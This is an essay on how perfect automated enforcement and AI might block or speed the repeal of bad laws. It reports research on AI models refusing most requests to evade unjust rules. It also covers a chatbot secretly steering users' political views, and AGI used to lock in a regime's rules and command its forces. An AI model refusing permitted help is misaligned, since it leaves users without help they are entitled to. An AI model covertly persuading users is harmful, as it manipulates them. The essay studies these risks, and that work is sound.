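Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the messaging service Signal, argued in a 2013 essay that perfect law enforcement could have prevented recent legal reforms. *The Value of Breaking the Law* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the essay's main passage. Minnesota had just legalized same-sex marriage, although gay sex was a crime there until 2001, and Washington and Colorado had recently legalized marijuana. Marlinspike asked how people could have decided on these changes if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, since nobody in those states would have used marijuana or seen a same-sex relationship.

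One of Schneier's readers objected that people could try banned behavior somewhere else. Societies can learn from other places, as Chinese demographers did from neighboring countries' birth rates. But this works only if other places have different laws, and the UN drug treaties, for example, have made most countries' drug laws very similar.

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, compares law-breaking to genetic mutation. Most mutations do not help, but a species with little variation adapts poorly when its environment changes. Custers argues that a legal system likewise needs some disobedience and lax enforcement, so that legislators and judges have alternatives to choose from. The analogy is loose, because a speeding driver does not create a new speed limit for anyone to select. Speeding does provide evidence of what happens when people drive faster, which makes the argument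 similar to Marlinspike's.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, add that legislators probably wrote many existing laws on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and therefore patchy. In an earlier experiment, they found that continuously measuring a car's speed could produce more than 500 tickets in an hour for a typical driver. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one stage should deliberately keep human judgment or delay in another. In Modesto, California, red-light cameras picked out suspected offenders, but a police officer checked every case and rejected about 20 percent. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that keeping human judgment also lets officers use their discretion against minorities.

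### Detecting, punishing and preventing

Even when a government detects every breach of a law, people can still break it and the government can still decide not to punish them. Calo's *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* discusses a distinction that the legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Lawrence Lessig draw between making punishment more likely, as a traffic camera does, and making the breach itself difficult or impossible, as a speed bump does with speeding. Zittrain worried that perfect enforcement of either kind could lock in mistakes.

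| | Detecting every breach | Punishing every breach | Making breach impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case in court | Possible, with good evidence | Possible, but perhaps only after the penalty | No offense to try, so someone must sue over the device |
| Civil disobedience | Possible, but never in secret | Possible at a fixed price | Impossible |
| Jury acquittal | Possible | Only if the penalty requires a trial | No trial |
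| Officials' discretion | Greater, because they know of more offenders | Little, unless designers build it in | Passes to the designer |

Detection alone may help reformers who want a test case, because nobody can dispute the facts. It is much more harmful to people who need to break a law quietly. It also gives officials more offenders to choose from, which is dangerous if they want to punish a critic.

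Automatic punishment takes the decision away from people who might have shown mercy. In 1851 a Boston crowd rescued Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped slavery, from a federal courtroom, and no jury convicted any of his rescuers. A system that fined them without a trial would have bypassed those juries. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns that people who want to challenge a law could also face penalties before a court hears their arguments.

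Automated enforcement goes furthest when it makes breaking the law impossible. In Calo's examples, Rosa Parks would never get to the front of the bus, and Henry David Thoreau's tax would come out of his paycheck automatically. People can still sue, but Custers points out that they often cannot tell who set a technical rule, and that the designer may be in another country.

### Grant's reply

In his inaugural address of March 1869, President Ulysses Grant promised to enforce all laws, including those he opposed. He said he knew no method of getting bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". On this view, lax enforcement helps a bad law survive, because most voters can ignore it and only the few people whom police pick out are punished.

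The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas, who argues that a state has a duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, gives the example of jaywalking rules in Ferguson, Missouri. Federal investigators found that police there enforced them disproportionately against Black residents. If cameras fined everyone who jaywalked, judges and legislators would have to pay too, and the rules would probably not last long. The lawyer Steven Foster develops this argument in *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, before rejecting it. In this argument, drivers whom cameras fined for going one mile an hour too fast would demand a higher limit. Once legislators had corrected the whole legal code this way, machines could apply it to everyone equally, without the prejudices of police and prosecutors.

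*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes how full enforcement could fail to bring about repeal, using a fictional machine called the Watcher that reports nearly every crime and publishes the offenders' names. The drug laws survive, although many people expect them to collapse within a week of being enforced against the children of legislators and chief executives. Each step that leads to this outcome is plausible. The named offenders are too disgraced to campaign for repeal, and rich offenders ask for mercy for themselves without challenging the law. The daily lists also alarm the public, and as fear of detection reduces drug use, the state can afford to punish those who continue.

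Voters who dislike strict enforcement can also end it while keeping the law. Iowa City kept its traffic laws but banned the use of automatic cameras to enforce them unless an officer at the scene saw the offense and issued the ticket in person. Supporters of a statewide camera ban in Iowa argued that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with traffic violations.

### Which argument fits the historical cases

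Several reversals began much as Grant would have predicted, with enforcement of the law. Denmark repealed its blasphemy clause only after prosecutors had revived it, although Custers cites blasphemy laws as rules that died out after police stopped enforcing them. In England, the prosecution of prominent men such as Lord Montagu for homosexual offences helped lead to the Wolfenden Committee. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made northern officials help return people who had escaped from slavery. When federal troops marched Anthony Burns through Boston to a ship in 1854, many northerners who had tolerated slavery turned against it. But Congress did not repeal the act until 1864, after most of the slave states had left the Union.

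Strict enforcement did not similarly help the people sterilized under eugenics laws or imprisoned for selling crack, because few of them had political influence. Better detection would not have changed this. Cameras can enforce a jaywalking rule against everyone in a city, but a law that applies only to inmates of institutions will never affect a legislator's family, however evenly officials enforce it.

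Marlinspike's argument best fits the reform of laws on homosexuality. If the police had caught everyone who broke those laws, far fewer gay people could have lived openly enough to change the minds of people who knew them. The argument also fits cannabis, which far more Americans have tried than heroin.

But law-breaking can also hide the evidence that reformers need. Chinese parents concealed births, which made it easier for officials to dismiss the census. The lawful pilot in Yicheng gave much clearer evidence.

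Strict enforcement is therefore most likely to bring repeal when a law affects ordinary voters, the penalty is mild enough for offenders to keep campaigning, and people already know what the banned conduct is like. Speed limits meet all three conditions. The freedom to break a law matters more when there are few offenders and most people fear the banned conduct without ever having seen it.

Under Prohibition, Americans could see both the drinking and the violence that enforcement caused. Calo imagines a version of Prohibition without either. A few years after repeal, a doctor at a chemical plant noticed that alcohol was making some workers sick. They had been in contact with disulfiram, which doctors now prescribe for alcoholism. Calo thinks the government probably would not have put the drug in city water supplies if someone had discovered it earlier. But if the government had, there would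 have been few illegal bars or gang wars to change anyone's mind about the ban. Drinkers would have been furious at first, but their grandchildren might never have thought of alcohol as something people could safely enjoy.

### Automated enforcement today

Most current systems detect suspected offenses and leave at least part of the decision to people. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live facial recognition cameras had scanned more than three million faces in a year. The scans led to 962 arrests and 10 false alerts, eight of them involving Black people.

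A serious fault can go unnoticed when the error rate is low. In December 2025 National Highways, which runs England's main roads, admitted that some cameras had been out of sync with variable speed limit signs. The fault had wrongly flagged about 2,650 drivers since 2021, out of more than six million camera activations, and took about four years to come to light. Hartzog and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to accept a computer's decision even when they suspect a malfunction.

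Benefit checks can penalize people before they have a chance to respond. In 2025 the British tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. Many had been on vacation, and the records did not show their return.

Online platforms remove far more material than courts could review. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed about 30 percent of the moderation decisions that users in the European Union appealed. This shows how much a right of appeal can matter, though the overall error rate is probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

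Technical barriers are spreading too, though a company can remove them as easily as it adds them. The Chinese manufacturer DJI used to program its drones not to fly near airports. In January 2025 it replaced most of these barriers in the United States with warnings, and no legislature had to vote on the change.

### AI models that refuse to help

People increasingly ask AI models what to do about rules they consider unfair. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how the models respond, using 1,290 AI-written requests for help evading rules made by authorities ranging from national governments to landlords. Some of the rules were fair and served as a comparison. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One example is a journalist trying to get around an authoritarian government's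 censorship. An automated check removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

Eighteen model versions from seven families failed to help with 75.4 percent of requests to evade bad rules and nearly 96 percent of requests to evade fair ones, so they did distinguish between the two, though not by much. Many requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, which may explain some of the failures, but the models still did not help with 59.6 percent of the requests that didn't call for it. In more than half of the responses about bad rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but it usually still declined to help.

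Models that helped more often were not necessarily better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests to evade bad rules, but also with a third of requests to evade fair ones. Some versions of GPT-5.4 helped with fewer than 10 percent of requests to evade bad rules.

These figures may overstate how obstructive the models are. Pattison and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it offers sympathy or legal alternatives but no way around the rule. They also left out requests for help with a complaint or a lawsuit, so the study does not show whether models help people contest rules lawfully. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

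Pattison and colleagues note that people used to share ways around bad rules on public forums, where others could find them. If people ask AI models privately instead, and the models decline, that shared knowledge may stop growing, which could matter for future reversals.

### Should AI agents always obey the law?

AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, raise a harder question because they could break the law themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that work for governments. The threat of lawsuits or prison restrains human officials to some extent, and some refuse illegal orders out of conscience. An AI agent built only to do what its superiors want would lack both of these reasons to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)* points out that the idea extends ordinary agency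 law, under which someone acting for an employer still has to obey the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider it far more important that an AI agent refrain from murder and respect the constitution than that it never jaywalk. They do not want agents to follow every law perfectly, and they leave open how strictly agents should follow lesser laws. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) likewise concludes that obedience to many laws should probably be imperfect, partly because automatic compliance could apply rules more strictly than legislators intended. Current practice is looser still. Kolt observes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models does not include obeying the law among its "hard constraints". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing laws were not designed for the combined effects of billions of AI agents, so obedience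 alone might not prevent harm.

An AI agent that obeys the law does not necessarily enforce it against others. A person whose AI assistant refuses to help with an illegal protest can still protest. But the more people depend on AI agents to travel, publish or move money, the closer those refusals come to making the protest impossible.

In government, law-following agents would protect people from officials who exceed their powers, which is a strong argument for them. They would also carry out bad laws more reliably than human officials do. Some of this danger is avoidable, because the law often allows mercy. Prosecutors may decline a case, and an AI prosecutor could do the same if legislators preserved that choice. But some laws allow no choice. The Fugitive Slave Act imposed a fine of $1,000 on any federal marshal who refused to carry out a warrant. A human marshal could pay the fine or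 deliberately search the wrong house, but an AI agent that strictly followed the law would have found the fugitive and sent him back.

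## How AI could affect opinion, dissent and rulers' dependence on people

Past reversals depended partly on officials who disobeyed bad laws. They also required people who disagreed with the majority and won others over, and rulers who needed the cooperation of workers and soldiers who might refuse it. AI could weaken each of these conditions, but it could also make bad laws easier to find and challenge.

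### When people and an AI learn from each other

Developers train language models on what people write, and people then ask the models for answers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could produce *lock-in*, in which a false or harmful belief becomes so dominant that, in practice, people can no longer change it.

Their model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person adjusts their estimate toward it. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and report that confidence back to the AI.

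Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group locks in an error when

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

With 101 agents (100 people and the AI), if both weights are 0.09, the left side is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. The echo fades, and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the right answer. If both weights are 0.11, the left side is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21 percent each time it travels from the people to the AI and back. The echo then grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements soon outweigh everything people learn later.

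Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, since a weight of just over 0.1 is not much trust. But the condition is harder to meet if the AI averages opinions, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01. The left side is then 100 × 0.01 × *λ*₂, or *λ*₂, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows.

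Other assumptions could fail too. In the model, people never talk to each other, and the AI learns only from them. Real people check facts, and developers increasingly train models on problems with verifiable answers. The theorem shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, so the error could be small. Moral questions have no measurable answer, but experience can correct opinion in a similar way, as the violence of the 1920s did for Prohibition.

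The team also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing what they all believed. On all four topics, which included population decline and campaign finance, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

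For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, and whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences should change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would suggest the new version caused it. The trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas bent downward at all three switches they could study.

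Over the year, however, the variety of these ideas fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who uses it mostly for spreadsheets may hold unusual views about prisons. The study gives a reason to keep measuring, but it does not show that anyone's moral beliefs have locked in.

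### The moral leanings of models

If AI models do influence moral opinion, it matters which views they favor and whether those views can change. *ProgressGym*, a 2024 project that Qiu also led, was an early attempt to train models on moral change. It uses 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to produce 18 historical models, two for each century. Researchers can then test whether a training method keeps up with changing values, predicts how they will change next, or avoids holding them back when people and AI influence each other.

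The last two tests score a model higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. Eugenics would have counted as progress by that standard in 1910. Each step also covers a whole century, so the adoption and repeal of Prohibition fall within the same step, and a model couldn't learn how people correct a mistake within a lifetime. The historical models are modern models trained further on old books, so their output probably still reflects some modern attitudes.

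Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 ordinary models rate how wrong people's behavior was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying answers in an exam or a girl taking the car against her father's orders. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average rated cruelty and unfairness as more wrong and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less wrong. For nearly every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the public's.

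*Growth First, Care Second* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 5,728 real dilemmas posted on Reddit, such as whether to leave a small town for a city. The models consistently favored exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. This need not contradict Kirgis, because condemning someone who mocks an amputee is different from advising someone to stay home for a friend's sake. The study compared values with each other, not models with human advisers, so people on Reddit might have the same preference.

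Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. But if the leading models share a moral outlook, they could make some reversals easier and others harder. Someone who wants to repeal a law that punishes disobedience would get sympathetic advice from them, while someone who thinks society has come to undervalue loyalty might not.

AI agents also influence each other. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language models play a naming game much like the one Centola used with people. The models agreed on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority could then overturn the agreed name. The size of the minority required varied greatly. The game had no moral content, but it suggests a practical difference between human and artificial dissenters. Ordinary people with unusual views tend to drift toward the majority, whereas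 anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of agents that never do. A government could use such agents to make its supporters look more numerous, which would encourage real dissenters to stay quiet.

### Open and hidden persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. In three experiments totalling about 16,000 text conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues and prepared for hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

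| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

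The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's views more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

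When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could influence people secretly during everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

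Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers did detect a small effect on a more sensitive three-question scale. One conversation with open persuasion shifted support by 21 points, though they measured this immediately afterwards.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did see one barely changed their views either, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a long argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

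This is more reassuring about a company that wants to turn voters against their own opinions than about one that wants to keep opinions as they are. A chatbot could protect an existing law without changing anyone's mind, by leaving out criticism or giving dull answers about the subject. Freitas-Groff's referendum study suggests that laws survive longest when nobody is paying attention to them. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch slanted answers by sending a chatbot the same questions over time, but auditors would find omissions harder to spot than arguments.

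Dissenters have more to gain from open persuasion than incumbents do, because people's habits already favor incumbents. John Woolman spent years visiting Quaker slaveholders one at a time. A small group with no money for canvassers could now use AI to hold thousands of such conversations at once. In the British experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

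Dissenters would still have to get people into those conversations, and governments and large companies can pay for more of them. The companies that build the models also decide which positions the models can be used to promote. A ruler who controls those companies could prevent dissenters from using AI to make their case, much as Stalin denied geneticists access to newspapers. And because the effects of the conversations fade, a movement would need a way to keep people involved, as chapels and women's clubs once did.

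### What rulers need people for

Many past reversals succeeded because those in charge depended on the people who objected. Brazilian planters freed slaves who were already walking off the plantations and whom army officers did not want to chase. Soviet physicists could protect biologists because the party needed the physicists to build bombs. If AI systems had been able to do the plantation work and design the weapons, those in charge would have had less reason to give way.

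In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to shoot. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, and taxes from AI companies fund the government, the government loses much of its reason to respond to its citizens.

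Humans could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and the winners can use their profits to lobby against rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be practically irreversible, and say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

The pressure this argument describes is real, but its strength is uncertain. Retired people supply little labor and no soldiers, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government continued to answer to voters after the revenue arrived. Neither case is a full test, because pensioners have working children and Norway still needs its workers. But both suggest that institutions people built when governments needed their labor and military service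 can survive some decline in that need.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter disputes the claim that technical safety plans would not be enough, and points to *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct it. This would help if citizens controlled the AI, but a corrigible AI controlled by a ruler would accept the ruler's corrections and be more obedient than any human official.

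### A constitution that never dies

Death has also helped societies reverse commitments. China's and the Soviet Union's policies changed under new leaders, and the Quakers turned against slavery partly because older slaveholders died. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could remove the limit that death places on how long commitments last.

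Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government could use AGI to preserve its rules. The government would write the rules down and train an AGI to enforce them. It would give the AGI control of an AI police force and army, and store copies of it in several places so that no accident could destroy it. As later systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still followed the rules. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

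MacAskill adds other ways values could persist. Rulers might live indefinitely, or fill the government with digital copies of themselves. People may be able to choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children. A regime would then not need to suppress dissenters, because none would be born. He also thinks a ruler could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by starting with modest control and building on it. For example, ten secure years would give the ruler time to arrange another twenty, and those twenty would allow forty more.

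A ruler's chance of keeping power indefinitely depends on how fast the risk of losing it falls. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each period after that. The chance of never losing power is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 percent. If the risk stays at 10 percent, the ruler has a 35 percent chance of keeping power for ten periods and will almost certainly lose it eventually. Every dictatorship so far has been closer to the second case, because successors quarreled, technology changed or foreign rivals intervened. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of these sources of risk.

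In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, Robin Hanson argues that living forever does not make values stable. Companies, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values change a great deal. Software does not age, yet programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working. He adds that immortality does not give anyone power over everybody else, since a world could contain many competing immortals. Hanson thinks lasting control would require one AI to pull far ahead of all others very suddenly, which he considers unlikely.

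His examples are stronger evidence against the idea that values would freeze by accident than against the idea that someone could freeze them deliberately. Nations change partly because new citizens reinterpret old laws, and the plan that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe is designed to prevent that. The plan requires an AGI that keeps a fixed purpose for centuries, and nobody has shown how to build one. But an AGI that drifted from its purpose would not necessarily restore people's ability to change the law.

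A permanent constitution could include a procedure for amending it. An AGI that enforced Article V of the U.S. Constitution would have had to accept the repeal of Prohibition in 1933. But it would also have closed the speakeasies in 1920 and stopped Montana from giving up enforcement. Americans could still have repealed Prohibition, but they would have lacked much of the experience that made them want to.

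### Using AI to find and repeal old laws

AI could also speed up reversals by searching government records that nobody has time to read in full. American property deeds once commonly barred Black and Asian people from buying homes. The Supreme Court made such clauses unenforceable in 1948, but they stayed in the records, and in 2021 California ordered its counties to find and strike them. Researchers at Stanford trained an open language model to search Santa Clara County's collection of about 24 million deed documents, and estimated in a 2025 paper that it would save 86,500 hours of work.

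Also in 2025, San Francisco's city attorney used a Stanford tool to find every law that required city departments to write a report. There were hundreds, including one about newspaper racks that no longer existed, and the city attorney proposed dropping or combining many of them. That July, Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of all state regulations, though the state had already cut more than a quarter of its regulatory requirements without one.

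*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal rules and hoped to eliminate half of them by January 2026. The housing department used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in several places. The government fell far short of the target. Even when AI speeds up the review, agencies usually still have to publish a proposed repeal, consider comments and defend the repeal in court.

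The successes so far involve rules that hardly anyone defends, so AI is most useful against unenforced laws, which may be dangerous if someone revives them. It would have done little to help repeal Denmark's blasphemy clause, which legislators knew about for decades, and nothing to weaken the police departments and agencies that benefit from the war on drugs. AI also makes new rules easier to write. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI both to write laws and to suggest changes to existing ones, but its rulers will decide which suggestions to accept.

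AI might also help researchers identify a law's harms sooner. Faster research could have given Oregon's legislators more evidence when they ended drug decriminalization, though faster calculation alone would not settle how to account for fentanyl when estimating the policy's effects.

AI may more directly benefit people harmed by a bad law. Carrie Buck's lawyer called no witnesses, and Jeffrey Dudgeon took five years to win his case in Strasbourg. AI can now explain a statute or draft an appeal for someone who cannot afford a lawyer. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, had used AI tools to overturn her eviction and avoid tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and back rent. But by the end of that year, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of cases in which people gave courts citations or quotations invented by AI, and many of those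 people had no lawyer to catch the mistake.
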